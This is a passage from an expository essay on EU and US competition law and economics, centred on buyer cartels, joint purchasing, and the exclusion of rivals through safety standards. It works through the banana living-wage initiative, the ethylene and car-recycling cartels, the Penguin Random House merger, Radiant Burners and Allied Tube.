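Companies sometimes cooperate to raise pay. A group of German retailers drew up a plan to promote living wages, which cover the basic needs of workers and their families, on the plantations that grow their own-brand bananas. *Albany* did not apply to the retailers because they neither employed the plantation workers nor bargained collectively with them. Under competition law, they were competing buyers of bananas making plans together.

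The Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, announced in January 2022 that it had no objection to the retailers' banana initiative. The retailers had voluntarily committed to common standards and to selling more bananas produced under them. They would not exchange information on purchase prices or margins, and had not agreed on a minimum price or a compulsory surcharge. The initiative passed because it restricted competition so little, and the authority did not have to weigh higher plantation wages against higher shop prices.

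A stronger agreement would have required comparing the benefit to shoppers with the extra amount they paid. Suppose the retailers had imposed a surcharge of €0.05 a kilo on 100 million kilos and passed all €5m to the workers. The Commission's 2023 guidelines allow firms to count as a consumer benefit what buyers would willingly pay for the good of others. If shoppers valued the better wages at €0.03 a kilo on average, that benefit would be €3m, which is €2m less than the surcharge. The agreement would fail because the workers' €5m would not count, even if it doubled their pay.

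The surcharge would not qualify for exemption even under the Dutch authority's more generous reading, because the plantation workers are not consumers in any market the agreement affects. Their wages count under Article 101(3) only to the extent that people buying bananas in Germany care about those wages and are willing to pay for higher ones.

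## Lower prices paid to suppliers by buyers acting together

The German banana retailers were competing buyers who wanted the people at the other end of the supply chain to earn more, but buyers who cooperate usually want to pay less. They can do this in two different ways, one of which tends to harm shoppers while the other may benefit them.

### Two ways to pay less

In *Mergers that Harm Sellers*, a 2018 article on American merger law, Hemphill and Rose distinguish classical monopsony power from bargaining leverage. Buyers use classical monopsony power against many small, interchangeable sellers, as the employers' cartel did when it lowered wages by hiring fewer people. Bargaining leverage matters where both sides have some market power and negotiate a price, as a hospital does with an insurer, or a newspaper with an AI developer that wants its archive. The price then depends partly on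 how badly each side would do if the talks failed. If two insurers merge, the hospital can no longer turn to one when talks with the other fail, so it accepts a lower price, though it may still treat just as many patients.

Suppose a group of jam makers buys 1,000 tonnes of fruit a year at €500 a tonne. In the first case, the fruit comes from many small growers, and the jam makers agree to buy a fifth less. The growers with the highest costs drop out, and the price of fruit falls to €440 a tonne. Less jam reaches the shops, so its price rises by the equivalent of €50 per tonne of fruit.

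In the second case one large cooperative grows all the fruit, and a tonne is worth €600 to a jam maker. If the cooperative falls out with one jam maker, another will take the fruit for €400. Splitting the difference between €400 and €600 gives the price of €500. Once the jam makers negotiate as a group, the cooperative's only alternative is a juice factory that pays €280, and splitting the difference gives €440. The jam makers still buy all 1,000 tonnes. Suppose they also compete hard enough in the shops to pass on a third of the saving. (Cheaper jam would sell slightly better, which the table ignores.)

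| Effect of the agreement, per year | Jam makers buy less | Jam makers bargain together |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fruit bought, tonnes | 1,000 → 800 | 1,000 → 1,000 |
| Price of fruit, per tonne | €500 → €440 | €500 → €440 |
| Growers | −€54,000 | −€60,000 |
| Jam makers | +€88,000 | +€40,000 |
| Shoppers | −€45,000 | +€20,000 |
| **Sum** | **−€11,000** | **€0** |

The first agreement fails the fair-share condition and the second meets it, although the growers lose more in the second. The result depends entirely on the effect on shoppers. If the jam makers in the first case sold in a much wider market, like the exporters in the wage example, the effect on shoppers would be zero and the growers would still lose €54,000.

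### What lower prices do to suppliers later

The second column covers a single year. Suppose picking and tending the fruit costs the cooperative €350 a tonne, and replacing its old trees would add €110. It would replace them if the price were €500 a tonne. At €440 it keeps picking, because the price covers its running costs, but it doesn't replace the trees. For perhaps ten years the only visible change is cheaper jam. If the harvest then shrinks by 200 tonnes and shoppers start losing €45,000 a year, as in the first column, seven years of those losses outweigh the ten years of gains, even at a discount rate of 5 percent. An assessment that covered only the first five years would leave out these losses.

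Jam makers need fruit, so they have a reason to sign a long contract at €470, which would let the cooperative plant new trees. That reason is weaker if they can replace the cooperative's fruit with fruit from elsewhere, or if each jam maker hopes the others will pay. The cooperative may also fear that the group will reopen the price once the trees are planted. The European Commission, in its 2023 Horizontal Guidelines, considers the risk to investment greatest where the buyers account for a large share of purchases and the suppliers have little power of their own, especially if the suppliers have invested specifically to serve those buyers. It warns that such suppliers may also reduce the range or quality of their products. A supplier will eventually close if its price no longer covers even its running costs, which for the cooperative means a price below €350.

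The support for these effects is mostly theoretical. Hemphill and Rose cite economic models in which lower payments to sellers reduce their incentive to invest. They think the harm from lost innovation could be far larger than the short-run losses, but they expect it to be hard to quantify and to vary from market to market. An authority may therefore be unable to quantify the largest harm in a case.

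Smaller buyers can also suffer through the waterbed effect, in which a discount for large buyers leads to higher prices for small ones, much as pressing down one side of a waterbed raises the other. This requires some change in the small buyers' position, because a supplier that could profitably charge them more would have done so already. The common explanation that the supplier has to recover its lost margin somewhere is weak for the same reason.

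The large chains may use their discount to cut prices and take customers from the small shop. Suppose switching suppliers would cost the shop €2,000 in new arrangements. If it buys 100 tonnes a year, that is €20 a tonne, so its present supplier can charge up to €20 a tonne more than the alternative. If its purchases fall to 80 tonnes, the supplier can charge up to €25 more. This happens only if the chains pass on their discounts and switching has a real fixed cost. The discounts may also drive some suppliers out, leaving less competition for the small shops' business unless others take their place.

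Economists have found the waterbed effect easier to model than to observe. Small shops pay more anyway because small deliveries cost more, so a price gap alone does not prove the effect. An authority would have to show that the gap widened because of the large buyers' discount. Even then, the small shops' lost profit would not count under the fair-share condition. Higher prices for their customers might count if the assessment covered everyone who buys in the relevant market.

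### Joint purchasing and buyer cartels

European law classifies buyers' agreements by how the buyers deal with the supplier, not by these two mechanisms. In a joint purchasing arrangement, the buyers negotiate as a group or through a representative, and the supplier knows it. The European Commission does not generally treat this as a restriction by object. It does treat a buyer cartel as one. In a buyer cartel, the buyers coordinate among themselves and then deal with the supplier separately. They might agree on a maximum price, divide up the suppliers, or tell one another how their talks are going. A written agreement that binds the members helps show that a joint purchasing arrangement is genuine, but openness is not a complete defence, since the Commission has punished buyer cartels that did not operate entirely in secret.

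Two of the Commission's examples illustrate this distinction. In the first, five recycling firms with 12 percent of the market for used mobile phones agree on a maximum price per phone but buy separately. This is a buyer cartel, so an authority does not need to define the market or measure any harm. In the second, five steel makers with 40 percent of purchases set up a joint venture that gets 20 percent off the price of iron ore. An authority has to examine the effects of this arrangement because it does not restrict competition by object, even though the mine may well have lost far more than the phone collectors.

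One reason for the difference is that a supplier that knows it faces a group can ask for something in return, such as a larger guaranteed order. Another is that a group order may be cheaper to fill. Neither applies when buyers secretly agree on a price ceiling. But the steel makers' openness doesn't improve the mine's alternatives if the talks fail.

For genuine joint purchasing, the Commission considers market power unlikely in most cases if the members have no more than 15 percent of both the purchasing market and the selling market. The purchasing market includes the buyers that suppliers could turn to if the price fell slightly. Above 15 percent, the Commission examines the arrangement in detail. It would probably refuse an exception to two supermarket chains with 60 percent of their selling market, because they would have little reason to pass on their savings. Six retailers from different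 countries would probably qualify, since each faces strong competition at home. A lump-sum payment from the supplier, like other savings on fixed costs, is less likely to benefit shoppers than a lower price per tonne.

The law firm Van Bael & Bellis (2023) observed that the new guidelines give more consideration to the effects on sellers. The no-elimination condition protects suppliers because it also applies to the purchasing market, so a group that left them with no other buyer could not use cheaper products to justify the agreement. The fair-share condition gives suppliers less protection. The Commission requires the pass-on to consumers to outweigh "any restrictive effects on competition", which could in principle include effects on suppliers, but it does not weigh a supplier's lost income against a shopper's gain in any of its seven examples.

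The Commission lists lower purchase prices among the efficiency gains from joint purchasing. In the second column of the table, the growers' €60,000 loss is the jam makers' €60,000 saving. The fair-share calculation leaves out the growers' loss and can also count the same money as a benefit. This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's older rule that savings from the mere exercise of market power do not count.

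### Ethylene and scrapped cars

Chemical companies turn ethylene, a gas, into PVC and other materials. Its price moves a lot, so many supply contracts refer to a monthly benchmark. To set the benchmark, two separate pairs of buyers and sellers have to agree on the same price for the coming month. From December 2011 to March 2017, Westlake, Orbia, Clariant and Celanese coordinated their negotiating strategies to push the benchmark down, according to the European Commission's *Antitrust* (2020). The cartel covered Belgium, France, Germany and the Netherlands.

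The Commission fined Clariant €155.8m, Celanese €82.3m and Orbia €22.4m, about €260m in all. Westlake avoided a fine of roughly €190m because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission said the cartel harmed ethylene sellers, and made its case without showing that anyone paid more for PVC. Polymeric's *LYB joins ethylene cartel damage claims* (2025) lists some very large companies among the producers suing for damages, including Shell, BASF, Dow and LyondellBasell, so the suppliers harmed are not always the weaker party.

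The Commission normally bases a cartel's fine on the value of its sales. In this case it used the value of purchases instead, and added 10 percent because the cartel had probably lowered that value. Without such an increase, a buyer cartel that pushed prices down further would have its fine based on a smaller sum.

European law entitles the last owner of a worthless car to hand it over for recycling free of charge, with the manufacturer paying if necessary. Auto Recycling World's *Commission fines car manufacturers and association €458 million* reports that the Commission found two agreements among carmakers in the end-of-life vehicles case. The carmakers agreed to pay dismantlers nothing for treating old cars, on the theory that the scrap made the work profitable enough. They also agreed not to advertise how much of a car was recyclable or how much recycled material a new one contained.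 The conduct ran from 29 May 2002 to 4 September 2017.

In April 2025 the Commission fined 15 manufacturers and their trade association, ACEA, about €458m in total. Delano reported that Volkswagen's fine of €127.7m was among the largest and that ACEA was fined €500,000. Mercedes-Benz, which had exposed the cartel, paid nothing. In setting the fines, the Commission took account of the number of cars involved, which avoided the difficulty of basing a fine on purchases made at a price of zero.

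Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided a parallel case on the same day. Its *Anti-competitive conduct in relation to vehicle recycling and advertising of recycling-related features* (2025) uses emails and minutes to show how carmakers responded when a supplier asked for money. Scrap metal prices had dropped by late 2015, and an Opel employee wrote that some dismantlers were "pretty close to the edge". In October 2016 Autogreen, which ran a network of dismantlers for several carmakers, sent the carmakers forecasts of what it would cost them to pay £50, £75 or £100 a car. It wanted to offer owners more for their old cars and so bring more of them into its network. Mercedes-Benz drafted a proposal to pay £100 but never carried it out. In March 2017 an Opel employee called a meeting of the carmakers, citing an "urgent need to align our positions", and the CMA found that some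 of them coordinated their response so as to avoid paying per car.

The CMA conceded that without the agreement the price might sometimes have been zero anyway, or that dismantlers might have paid the carmakers. It still treated the agreement as a restriction by object, because the law protects competition over the price whether or not the supplier makes a loss. The dismantlers' actual losses are therefore unknown. The car owners whom Autogreen hoped to pay more may also have lost something. Any benefit to people buying new cars must have been tiny, since even £100 passed on in full would hardly change the price of a car.

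The agreement to stay silent about recycling fits more easily into a test built around buyers, because it deprived car buyers of information they might have used to choose a car. It also accounted for most of the British fines. The CMA's *Car industry settles competition law case* gives a total of £77.7m, of which only about £15.8m was for the buyer cartel. That split partly reflects turnover in each market, so it does not measure who suffered more.

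### Authors' advances

The US government won a large merger case in 2022 by arguing that the deal would harm suppliers. Penguin Random House, the country's biggest book publisher, had agreed to buy Simon & Schuster, the third biggest, for $2.175 billion. Judge Florence Pan blocked the deal under the Clayton Act, which prohibits mergers that may substantially lessen competition.

The suppliers in *United States of America v. Bertelsmann SE & Co. KGaA* (2022), decided by the US District Court for the District of Columbia, were authors. A publisher pays an author an advance against future royalties, and the author keeps it even if the royalties never reach that amount. Judge Pan cited testimony that royalties fall short of the advance in more than 85 percent of contracts for expected top sellers. For those authors, the advance is effectively the price the publisher pays for the book.

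Judge Florence Pan, who blocked the merger of Penguin Random House and Simon & Schuster, accepted that the rights to books with advances over $250,000 formed a market, as Publishers Weekly's *In Written Opinion, Judge Florence Pan Shreds Blocked PRH, S&S Merger* (2022) reported. The merged company would have had 49 percent of that market, more than twice its nearest competitor's share, according to Fortune (2022). Legal Dive reported an estimate that advances for top-selling authors negotiating with Penguin Random House could fall by 4 percent, or $10,000 on a $250,000 advance. Authors Alliance's *Judge Blocks Penguin Random House/Simon & Schuster Merger* (2022) noted that the government had focused on authors rather than the general public, and that Pan did the same. Simon & Schuster's owner called off the sale two weeks after Pan released her full opinion.

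Bargaining leverage describes the book trade better than monopsony, the term Pan used for the government's case, because books are not interchangeable and publishers negotiate for about 60 percent of those with advances over $250,000, buying the rest at auction. An advance is a fixed cost, so cutting it would probably not change the book's price. Readers might still lose later, though the government did not need to prove that to win. The journalist Charles Duhigg testified that an advance let him take time off from his job to write, and smaller advances could mean that some books never appear.

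### Whether a lower input price is a benefit

Hemphill and Rose had made the general argument four years earlier. They maintain that harm to sellers is enough for a court to block a merger, even if consumers lose nothing and the merged firm buys as much as before. On their account, the law protects a firm's trading partners, whether those are customers or suppliers. Courts talk about consumer welfare, they say, because most cases happen to involve sellers. They point to a 1948 Supreme Court case about companies that fixed what they paid for sugar beet. They also criticise the US Federal Trade Commission for taking the position in several matters that a loss to suppliers counts only if the quantity falls. Under that position the small growers in the jam example would have a case, but the cooperative would not. (Hemphill discloses that he was an expert witness in a case alleging harm to sellers.)

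Many competition lawyers presume instead that joint buying helps consumers. The Competition Law Association argues that when buyers bargain collectively and reduce their input costs, consumer prices will probably fall. It accepts that buyers can do harm if they have market power or use the arrangement to hide a cartel. It knew of only seven European Commission decisions on buyer cartels in twenty years.

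The presumption is wrong for classical monopsony. Like the employers' cartel, the jam makers have no reason to expand. They pay €440 a tonne for 800 tonnes of fruit, but one more tonne would cost the group about €680 because buying it would raise the price of every tonne. They therefore pay less for fruit but also make less jam, and if they supply most of the market, jam becomes more expensive.

When buyers get a discount through bargaining leverage, the presumption is often right in the short run, provided that the discount applies to each unit and the buyers compete when they sell. It is most convincing where the supplier was charging far more than its costs. A cooperative that sells at €500 but could cover all its costs, including new trees, at €460 can afford to lower its price, and people would buy more jam if it were cheaper. But the same bargaining can push the price below €460, and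 shoppers will not notice the effects for years.

Hemphill and Rose would not let the merging firms rely on such a discount even if shoppers received all of it, because it comes from reduced competition between buyers. They make an exception for real savings. If €20 of the cooperative's €60 discount reflected the lower cost of delivering to one warehouse in full lorries, they would count that €20, because delivering the fruit would use less labour and fuel. They would not count the other €40, which only moves money from the growers to the jam makers and their customers, but it could count under the Commission's guidelines on joint purchasing.

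## Rivals shut out by common standards and joint refusals to deal

Growers and authors whose buyers act together still have a deal, though on worse terms, while a firm shut out by its competitors may have none. Lawyers call such exclusion "foreclosure", meaning conduct that denies rivals the inputs, customers or approvals they need to compete. In the household-product example, the common design foreclosed an entrant, and the fair-share calculation left out the entrant's €1m loss. Leaving it out is partly reasonable, because ordinary competition also costs rivals money. But when a rival disappears, buyers may lose the chance of a cheaper or better product, and they rarely notice the loss if the product was never offered to them.

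### How a safety certificate can close a market

Suppose three large makers of bicycle helmets agree on a safety certificate and persuade the main retail chains to stock only certified helmets. Each large maker sells four million helmets a year at €40. A small maker sells 100,000 at the same price. Every maker spends €34 to produce a helmet. Certification costs each maker €1.2m a year in tests, audits and paperwork, however many helmets it sells.

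| | Each large maker | Small maker |
|---|---:|---:|
| Helmets sold per year | 4,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Earnings after production costs | €24.0m | €0.6m |
| Cost of the certificate | €1.2m | €1.2m |
| Cost of the certificate per helmet | €0.30 | €12.00 |
| Earnings after the certificate | €22.8m | −€0.6m |

The small maker would have to double its sales to pay for the certificate, with nothing left for rent or designers. It will probably close, or sell uncertified helmets through any shops that still take them. If the four firms had split the same €4.8m bill in proportion to sales, each firm would have paid about 40 cents a helmet.

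Shoppers see little of this at first. The certificate is a fixed cost, so it gives the large makers no direct reason to charge more. Helmets still cost €40 and may be a little safer. Any harm to shoppers comes later, when the large makers have one fewer competitor and newcomers find it harder to enter. A price rise of 30 cents would cover the large makers' spending on the certificate, and anything above that would be extra profit.

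A standard can also exclude a rival by barring its design. If helmets must have a foam liner of a certain thickness, a firm that makes inflatable helmets cannot comply, even if its helmets protect the head better. A standard that only requires helmets to withstand a certain blow allows any design that passes the test. Performance standards are therefore usually easier for newcomers to meet than design standards, although an inflatable helmet that works may still fail a test designed for foam.

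### Raising rivals' costs

In *Anticompetitive Exclusion*, Krattenmaker and Salop (1986) worked out when a firm can profit from raising its competitors' costs. They wrote about contracts in which a supplier agrees not to sell to the buyer's competitors, or to charge them more.

American courts had often assumed that a firm which ties up a supplier leaves less for everyone else. Critics replied that the firm also stops buying from the other suppliers, so its rivals can move to those suppliers and pay no more than before. Krattenmaker and Salop thought the critics were often right but described four ways rivals' costs do go up.

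In a bottleneck, a firm controls all the cheapest sources of something its rivals need. A group of railroads acquired the only railway bridges across the Mississippi at St. Louis, so other railroads had to accept worse terms or build their own crossing. In "real foreclosure", a firm ties up enough of an ordinary input to drive up the price of the rest. The aluminium producer Alcoa reportedly got power companies to promise not to supply other aluminium makers, even though Alcoa bought no electricity from those companies. The other two methods, which the article calls the Cartel Ringmaster and the Frankenstein Monster, work through collusion among suppliers. In the first, a buyer organises its suppliers to overcharge its rivals. In the second, it signs up all but one or two of the suppliers, and the remaining ones can then charge the rivals a monopoly price.

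A safety seal most resembles a bottleneck, because approval is an input, like electricity, that is often available from only one source. The article set aside agreements solely among competitors, because courts were already likely to condemn them outright, but it traced the same techniques to earlier cases of collaboration among competitors. Its analysis therefore extends fairly easily to incumbents who jointly run a certificate.

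Higher costs for a rival don't necessarily hurt buyers, so Krattenmaker and Salop proposed that a court ask first whether the conduct unavoidably and significantly raises competitors' costs, and then whether this lets the excluding firm raise its own price above the competitive level. Many complaints would fail at the second step. Raising the price of an input from $10 to $10.01 changes nothing, and neither does raising it from $1 to $2 if the other inputs cost $1,000. Even when a rival's costs rise a lot, other firms may make up for its lost output if they can expand and want to. Exclusion harms buyers when those firms can't expand cheaply, or when so few are left that they prefer not to compete.

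Firms that have not yet entered also limit the price. Suppose a newcomer the size of the small helmet maker needs €6 a helmet for its overheads. It will enter once the price goes above €40, so the three large makers have a good reason not to raise it that far. With the certificate, the newcomer needs a price of €52. The large makers may still compete hard enough among themselves to keep the price at €40, but the threat of entry no longer forces them to.

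This strategy can be easier than predatory pricing, where a firm sells at a loss to drive out a rival and hopes to recover the money later. It doesn't require a firm to give up any profit or to be powerful already. A rival that survives with higher costs may not complain, because it too can sell at the higher price. Krattenmaker and Salop admitted that they couldn't prove the practice was widespread.

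### What the fair-share condition records

The fair-share test does not count the small helmet maker's lost income. It counts the buyers' losses only if someone can show what buyers would have paid, or what they could have bought, if the small maker had survived.

Suppose the certificate makes each of the large makers' helmets worth 25 cents more to the wearer, or €3m a year on 12 million helmets. Suppose the small maker was also developing a cheaper process that would have forced the price down by €1 from the sixth year, saving those buyers €12m a year. Over 15 years, at a discount rate of 5 percent, the safety benefit is worth €31m today and the lost price cuts €73m. If everyone knew the process would work, the agreement would clearly fail the condition.

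Nobody knows how likely the process was to work. If the chance was 50 percent, the expected loss is €36m and the agreement still fails. If it was 40 percent, the expected loss is €29m and the agreement passes. (Without discounting, it would have failed at 40 percent too, with €48m against €45m.) The outcome therefore depends on a probability that nobody could estimate to within ten percentage points. Courts also don't always multiply a loss by its probability. A court that counted only losses that were more likely than not would treat a 45 percent chance of losing €73m as zero, although the expected loss is €33m.

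The evidence is also poor in a way that favours the incumbents. The 25 cents comes from existing helmets, which engineers can test and shoppers can compare, while the €1 comes from a product that nobody has sold. The best witness is the small maker, which has an obvious reason to exaggerate its prospects.

European law takes potential competition into account. In *Generics (UK)* (2020), a case about payments that delayed cheaper versions of an antidepressant, the Court of Justice asked whether the excluded firms had real and concrete possibilities of entering the market, without requiring proof that they would have succeeded. This test makes it easier to show that an agreement restricts competition, but it doesn't measure the resulting loss to consumers. The incumbents then have to prove that buyers are fully compensated for an unmeasured harm. A strict authority would therefore reject their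 case, while a lenient one would compare the 25 cents with any price rise that had already happened, which may be zero.

Sometimes a rival is also a consumer. A railroad that pays to cross its competitors' bridge is a customer of the bridge's owners, so an excessive toll harms a consumer. If the owners refuse to let it cross, it buys nothing from them and has a weaker claim to be their customer. Harm from an overcharge could therefore carry more weight under the fair-share condition than harm from an outright refusal.

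### "Competition, not competitors"

The usual reason for disregarding the rival's own loss is that the law protects "competition, not competitors", as the US Supreme Court put it in *Brown Shoe* (1962). A firm with a better helmet takes sales from its rivals, and if the law made it pay for their losses, fewer firms would try to make better helmets. In the same judgment, the Court recognised that Congress also wanted to protect small, locally owned businesses, though lawyers quote that passage less often.

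A rival's lost profit can also be somebody else's gain. If the small maker's customers switch to equally good helmets at €40, the €600,000 it used to earn after production costs goes to the large makers. Counting that loss without the matching gain would exaggerate the harm.

Krattenmaker and Salop accepted that exclusion can waste resources even when the price stays the same, for instance by forcing a rival to use a worse input. They still would not have punished it unless the excluding firm gained power over price, because rivals could otherwise attack many kinds of efficient agreements. The law professor Liebeler thought even this test was too hard on the excluding firm, because it would count cost reductions only if they lowered prices directly and would ignore other gains in social wealth. His complaint resembles the one about workers and suppliers, except that the uncounted effects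 are benefits rather than harms.

The case for ignoring harm to excluded rivals is strong where many similar firms remain. In one of the 1986 article's examples, one of 25 makers of wooden matches gets two paper-clip suppliers to refuse to sell to a competitor. The competitor can presumably buy paper clips elsewhere, and the price of matches does not change.

It is much weaker when the excluded firm differs from those that stay. Three firms that have invested heavily in foam-moulding equipment have little reason to develop an inflatable helmet, since it would mostly replace sales of their own foam helmets. If they exclude the only firm that makes inflatable helmets, the product may disappear from the market too. The harm to a competitor is then also harm to competition, so the slogan gives no reason to ignore it.

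Even so, the rival's lost profit is a poor measure of the harm. The small helmet maker earned €600,000 a year, but it might have forced a price cut worth €12m a year to buyers. For a rival that merely copied the others, lost profit would overstate the harm. An authority that wants to protect future buyers has to work out what the excluded firm would have changed, which it can't infer from the firm's lost income.

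The slogan fits the fair-share condition better than it fits Article 101 as a whole. The Court of Justice held in the 2009 *GlaxoSmithKline* appeal that the prohibition also protects the structure of the market. A court can therefore find that an exclusionary standard restricts competition before any buyer has paid more. The no-elimination condition may then block the standard, however large its benefits are.

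### A gas seal and a fire code

Safety standards are hard to judge because they ought to exclude some products. A faulty gas burner can blow up a house, and the firms that know most about burners also sell them. Their warnings about a rival's product may be sincere, self-interested or both. The same doubt about motives underlies the dispute over whether AI safety rules protect incumbents.

Radiant Burners, a company in Lombard, Illinois, made a ceramic gas burner for heating houses. The American Gas Association tested burners and put a seal of approval on those that passed. According to the complaint in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Radiant Burners, Inc v. Peoples Gas Light and Coke Company* (1961), the tests followed no objective standard, and some of the company's competitors influenced the results. The company submitted its burner twice without getting the seal, although it maintained that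 the burner was safer and more efficient than approved ones. Gas utilities in the association refused to supply gas for burners without the seal, so customers couldn't use them.

The lower courts dismissed the case. The appeals court held that an injury to one competitor was not enough without economic harm to the public. It saw no such harm in the complaint, because the company had not shown that sales of burners had fallen appreciably or that the public had lost a product of "overall superiority". A fair-share assessment would look for similar evidence, and it has the same weakness. Buyers with plenty of approved burners to choose from may seem well served even if the best burner is missing.

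The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the decision in a short opinion. It relied on *Klor's*, in which it had ruled two years earlier for an appliance shop that accused a larger neighbour of getting manufacturers to cut off its supplies. The Court treated the refusal to provide gas as itself a kind of public harm that the Sherman Act forbids, so the company could pursue its claim without showing any wider loss to buyers. The Court was deciding only whether the complaint could go ahead and assumed its allegations were true, so the decision is not evidence that the burner was safe or that anyone rigged the tests.

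American courts later became less willing to treat joint refusals to deal as automatically illegal. In *Northwest Stationers* (1985), where a purchasing cooperative had expelled a member, the Supreme Court held that automatic condemnation required proof that the cooperative had market power or exclusive access to something essential for competing. A burner company without gas could probably still meet that requirement, but a shop that had lost one of several wholesalers might not.

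The other case, *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), had a full jury trial before it reached the U.S. Supreme Court. Electrical conduit is the tubing that carries wires through walls and floors. Almost all of it was steel until 1980, when Indian Head began to offer conduit made of PVC, a plastic. The company claimed that its product was more flexible, cheaper to install and less prone to short circuits. But the concern that PVC might burn and give off toxic fumes in a high-rise fire had a scientific basis.

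Indian Head needed PVC conduit to be included in the National Electrical Code, which the National Fire Protection Association, a private body, revised every three years. Many state and local governments adopted the code as law with little or no change. Even where they did not, testing laboratories normally refused to list products the code didn't cover, and many insurers refused to cover buildings that didn't comply. One of the association's expert panels approved PVC conduit, so the decision then depended on a simple majority vote at the 1980 annual meeting.

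Allied Tube, the country's largest producer of steel conduit, planned with others in the steel industry to fill the meeting with new members who would vote against PVC. They recruited 230 people and paid more than $100,000 in fees and expenses. Allied alone brought 155, including the wife of a sales director. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell them where to sit and when to vote. None of the recruits spoke at the meeting to explain their vote. PVC lost by 394 votes to 390. The association's board rejected an appeal, finding that the steel group had circumvented the rules but had not broken them.

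The jury found that Allied had acted at least partly from a genuine belief that plastic conduit was unsafe. It still found Allied liable because the company had subverted the process, harmed competition, and not chosen the least restrictive way to express its opposition. The code's later history suggests that a milder rule was available. In 1984 the association approved PVC conduit for buildings of fewer than three storeys, and in 1987 it approved it for all buildings. If the main worry was fumes in tall buildings, a rule limited to those buildings would have addressed it in 1981 as well.

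The jury awarded Indian Head $3.8m in lost profits, which American law triples. The award covered only the effect of the code in the marketplace, such as the stigma of being left out of it. Indian Head received nothing for the effect of governments adopting the code as law, although Allied itself argued that this caused most of the harm to competition. The award also did not measure what builders would have saved by using cheaper conduit. In this case somebody could at least have estimated those savings afterwards, because the product eventually reached the market.

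American competition law does not punish firms for lobbying governments, and Allied argued that this immunity covered its conduct because influencing the code was an effective way to influence legislation. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the defence by seven votes to two, observing that an agreement on a product standard is implicitly an agreement not to make, distribute or buy certain products. Private safety standards can still help competition if they rest on objective expert judgment and the procedure prevents members with an interest in stifling competition from biasing the result. Allied was free to argue its case before the association and to lobby legislatures, but it could not claim immunity for a result it obtained by packing the body that made the decision.

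Justice White's dissent warned that people who help write health and safety codes would now face antitrust liability if their work had anticompetitive effects and failed the rule of reason. That is a real drawback, especially if the threat of triple damages deters knowledgeable engineers from taking part. But the majority's holding applied only to interested parties who exercise decision-making power, and it left them free to submit evidence. The judges also noted that courts scrutinise joint efforts to enforce a private standard more strictly than agreement on the standard itself. By that distinction, the utilities' refusal to supply gas was worse than the competitors' refusal to grant a seal.

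### European conditions for sustainability standards

The European Commission's 2023 Horizontal Guidelines deal with standards in advance. They cover sustainability standards, such as rules on packaging waste or animal welfare, and the Commission considers these unlikely to harm competition appreciably if they meet six conditions:

1. The procedure is transparent, and all interested competitors can take part in choosing the standard.
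2. Firms that do not want to participate have no obligation, direct or indirect, to comply.
3. Participants may bind themselves to the standard but remain free to go beyond it.
4. They exchange no commercially sensitive information beyond what the standard requires.
5. Outsiders have effective and non-discriminatory access to the result, including the chance to adopt the standard or use its label later.
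6. The standard causes no significant rise in price or fall in quality, or the participants together have no more than 20 percent of any affected market.

A standard that does not meet one of these conditions needs an individual assessment and may have to satisfy Article 101(3), but it is not automatically unlawful.

Open participation would have done little for Indian Head, because open membership let the steel industry fill the meeting with its own voters. The Commission's separate conditions for ordinary technical standards are somewhat better, because they also call for objective and non-discriminatory rules on voting rights. But a rule of one vote per member is non-discriminatory on its face, and a small firm may still lose every vote under it. The American judges' demand for safeguards against biased decision-makers protects outsiders more directly.

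Outsiders probably benefit most from the condition that they need not comply with the standard, which lets a firm with a different design keep selling and leave the choice to customers. The condition also covers indirect obligations, such as the retailers' promise to stock only certified helmets, which would force the small maker to comply without any rule addressed to it. But if each retailer had made that choice separately, for fear of lawsuits over uncertified helmets, the agreement among the makers might meet the condition even though the small maker still lost its retailers. Insurers and testing laboratories had much the same effect on plastic conduit.

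Access to the resulting standard helps a firm that can afford to comply. The small helmet maker may apply for the certificate on the same terms as everyone else, but it would have to pay €1.2m a year. An authority could reasonably argue that access at this price is not "effective" for a firm that earns €600,000, but the large makers could easily reply that every firm is treated equally. A firm whose design the standard bars gains nothing from access unless it abandons the design. Freedom to go further than the standard has a similar limit. It protects a participant who wants to fit a thicker foam liner, but not one who wants to make an inflatable helmet, because that is a different kind of design rather than more of what the standard already requires.

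The sixth condition protects outsiders well when the participants rely on the 20 percent limit, since at least four-fifths of the market is then outside the agreement. The helmet makers hold over 99 percent, so they would have to rely on the other half of the condition, which concerns price and quality. They might well succeed, at least at first, because a fixed cost hardly changes the price and the certificate does not make existing helmets any worse.

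The European Commission has a stricter rule for deliberate exclusion. It treats the use of a standard as part of a wider plan to exclude actual or potential competitors as a restriction by object. One of its examples is producers of an established product colluding to keep a new technology out of an existing standard, which closely matches the steel industry's plan. An authority could then act without calculating what anyone would have saved on plastic conduit, but it would need evidence of the plan. The memberships the steel makers paid for and the instructions they gave voters provided plenty of evidence, but there would be very little if incumbents had set a costly test they sincerely believed in.

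## People affected by an agreement who buy nothing in the market

Unlike excluded rivals, many of the people affected by an agreement never wanted to buy or sell the product. Some live next to the factory, pay the taxes that fund the cleanup of its waste, or farm land on another continent where its raw materials grow. Others have not been born yet. Agreements between competitors can also affect farm animals, for example by deciding how much space they get.

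In Chapter 9 of its 2023 Horizontal Guidelines, on sustainability agreements, the European Commission accepts that markets neglect such effects and that competitors may sometimes have to cooperate to correct them. A firm that switches alone to a cleaner but more expensive process may lose customers to rivals that don't. The Commission therefore explains which of an agreement's wider benefits firms may count.

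### Three kinds of benefit

Individual use value is the benefit a buyer gets from using the product. For example, vegetables grown with organic fertiliser may taste better, and concentrated detergent may sell for less because smaller bottles cost less to ship.

Individual non-use value is what a buyer would pay for the product's effect on somebody else. A washing liquid that pollutes rivers less may clean clothes no better, but some people will pay extra for it. In the banana example, the €0.03 a kilo that shoppers would pay for better plantation wages was one such value. Firms can measure it with surveys, but the Commission warns that people's answers may differ from what they do in a shop. It also warns firms not to project their own preferences onto customers.

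An animal's welfare can hardly enter the calculation except through what consumers would pay to improve it. When Dutch companies planned to sell chicken raised to higher welfare standards, in a scheme known as Chicken of Tomorrow, the ACM surveyed consumers to find out how much they would pay. Galli and Santoni (2026), in *Green Rules, Fragmented Fields*, report that the ACM found the extra cost to consumers greater than the welfare benefits. Because the ACM valued those benefits at what consumers would pay, the same improvement in the chickens' lives would have counted for less if consumers had cared less.

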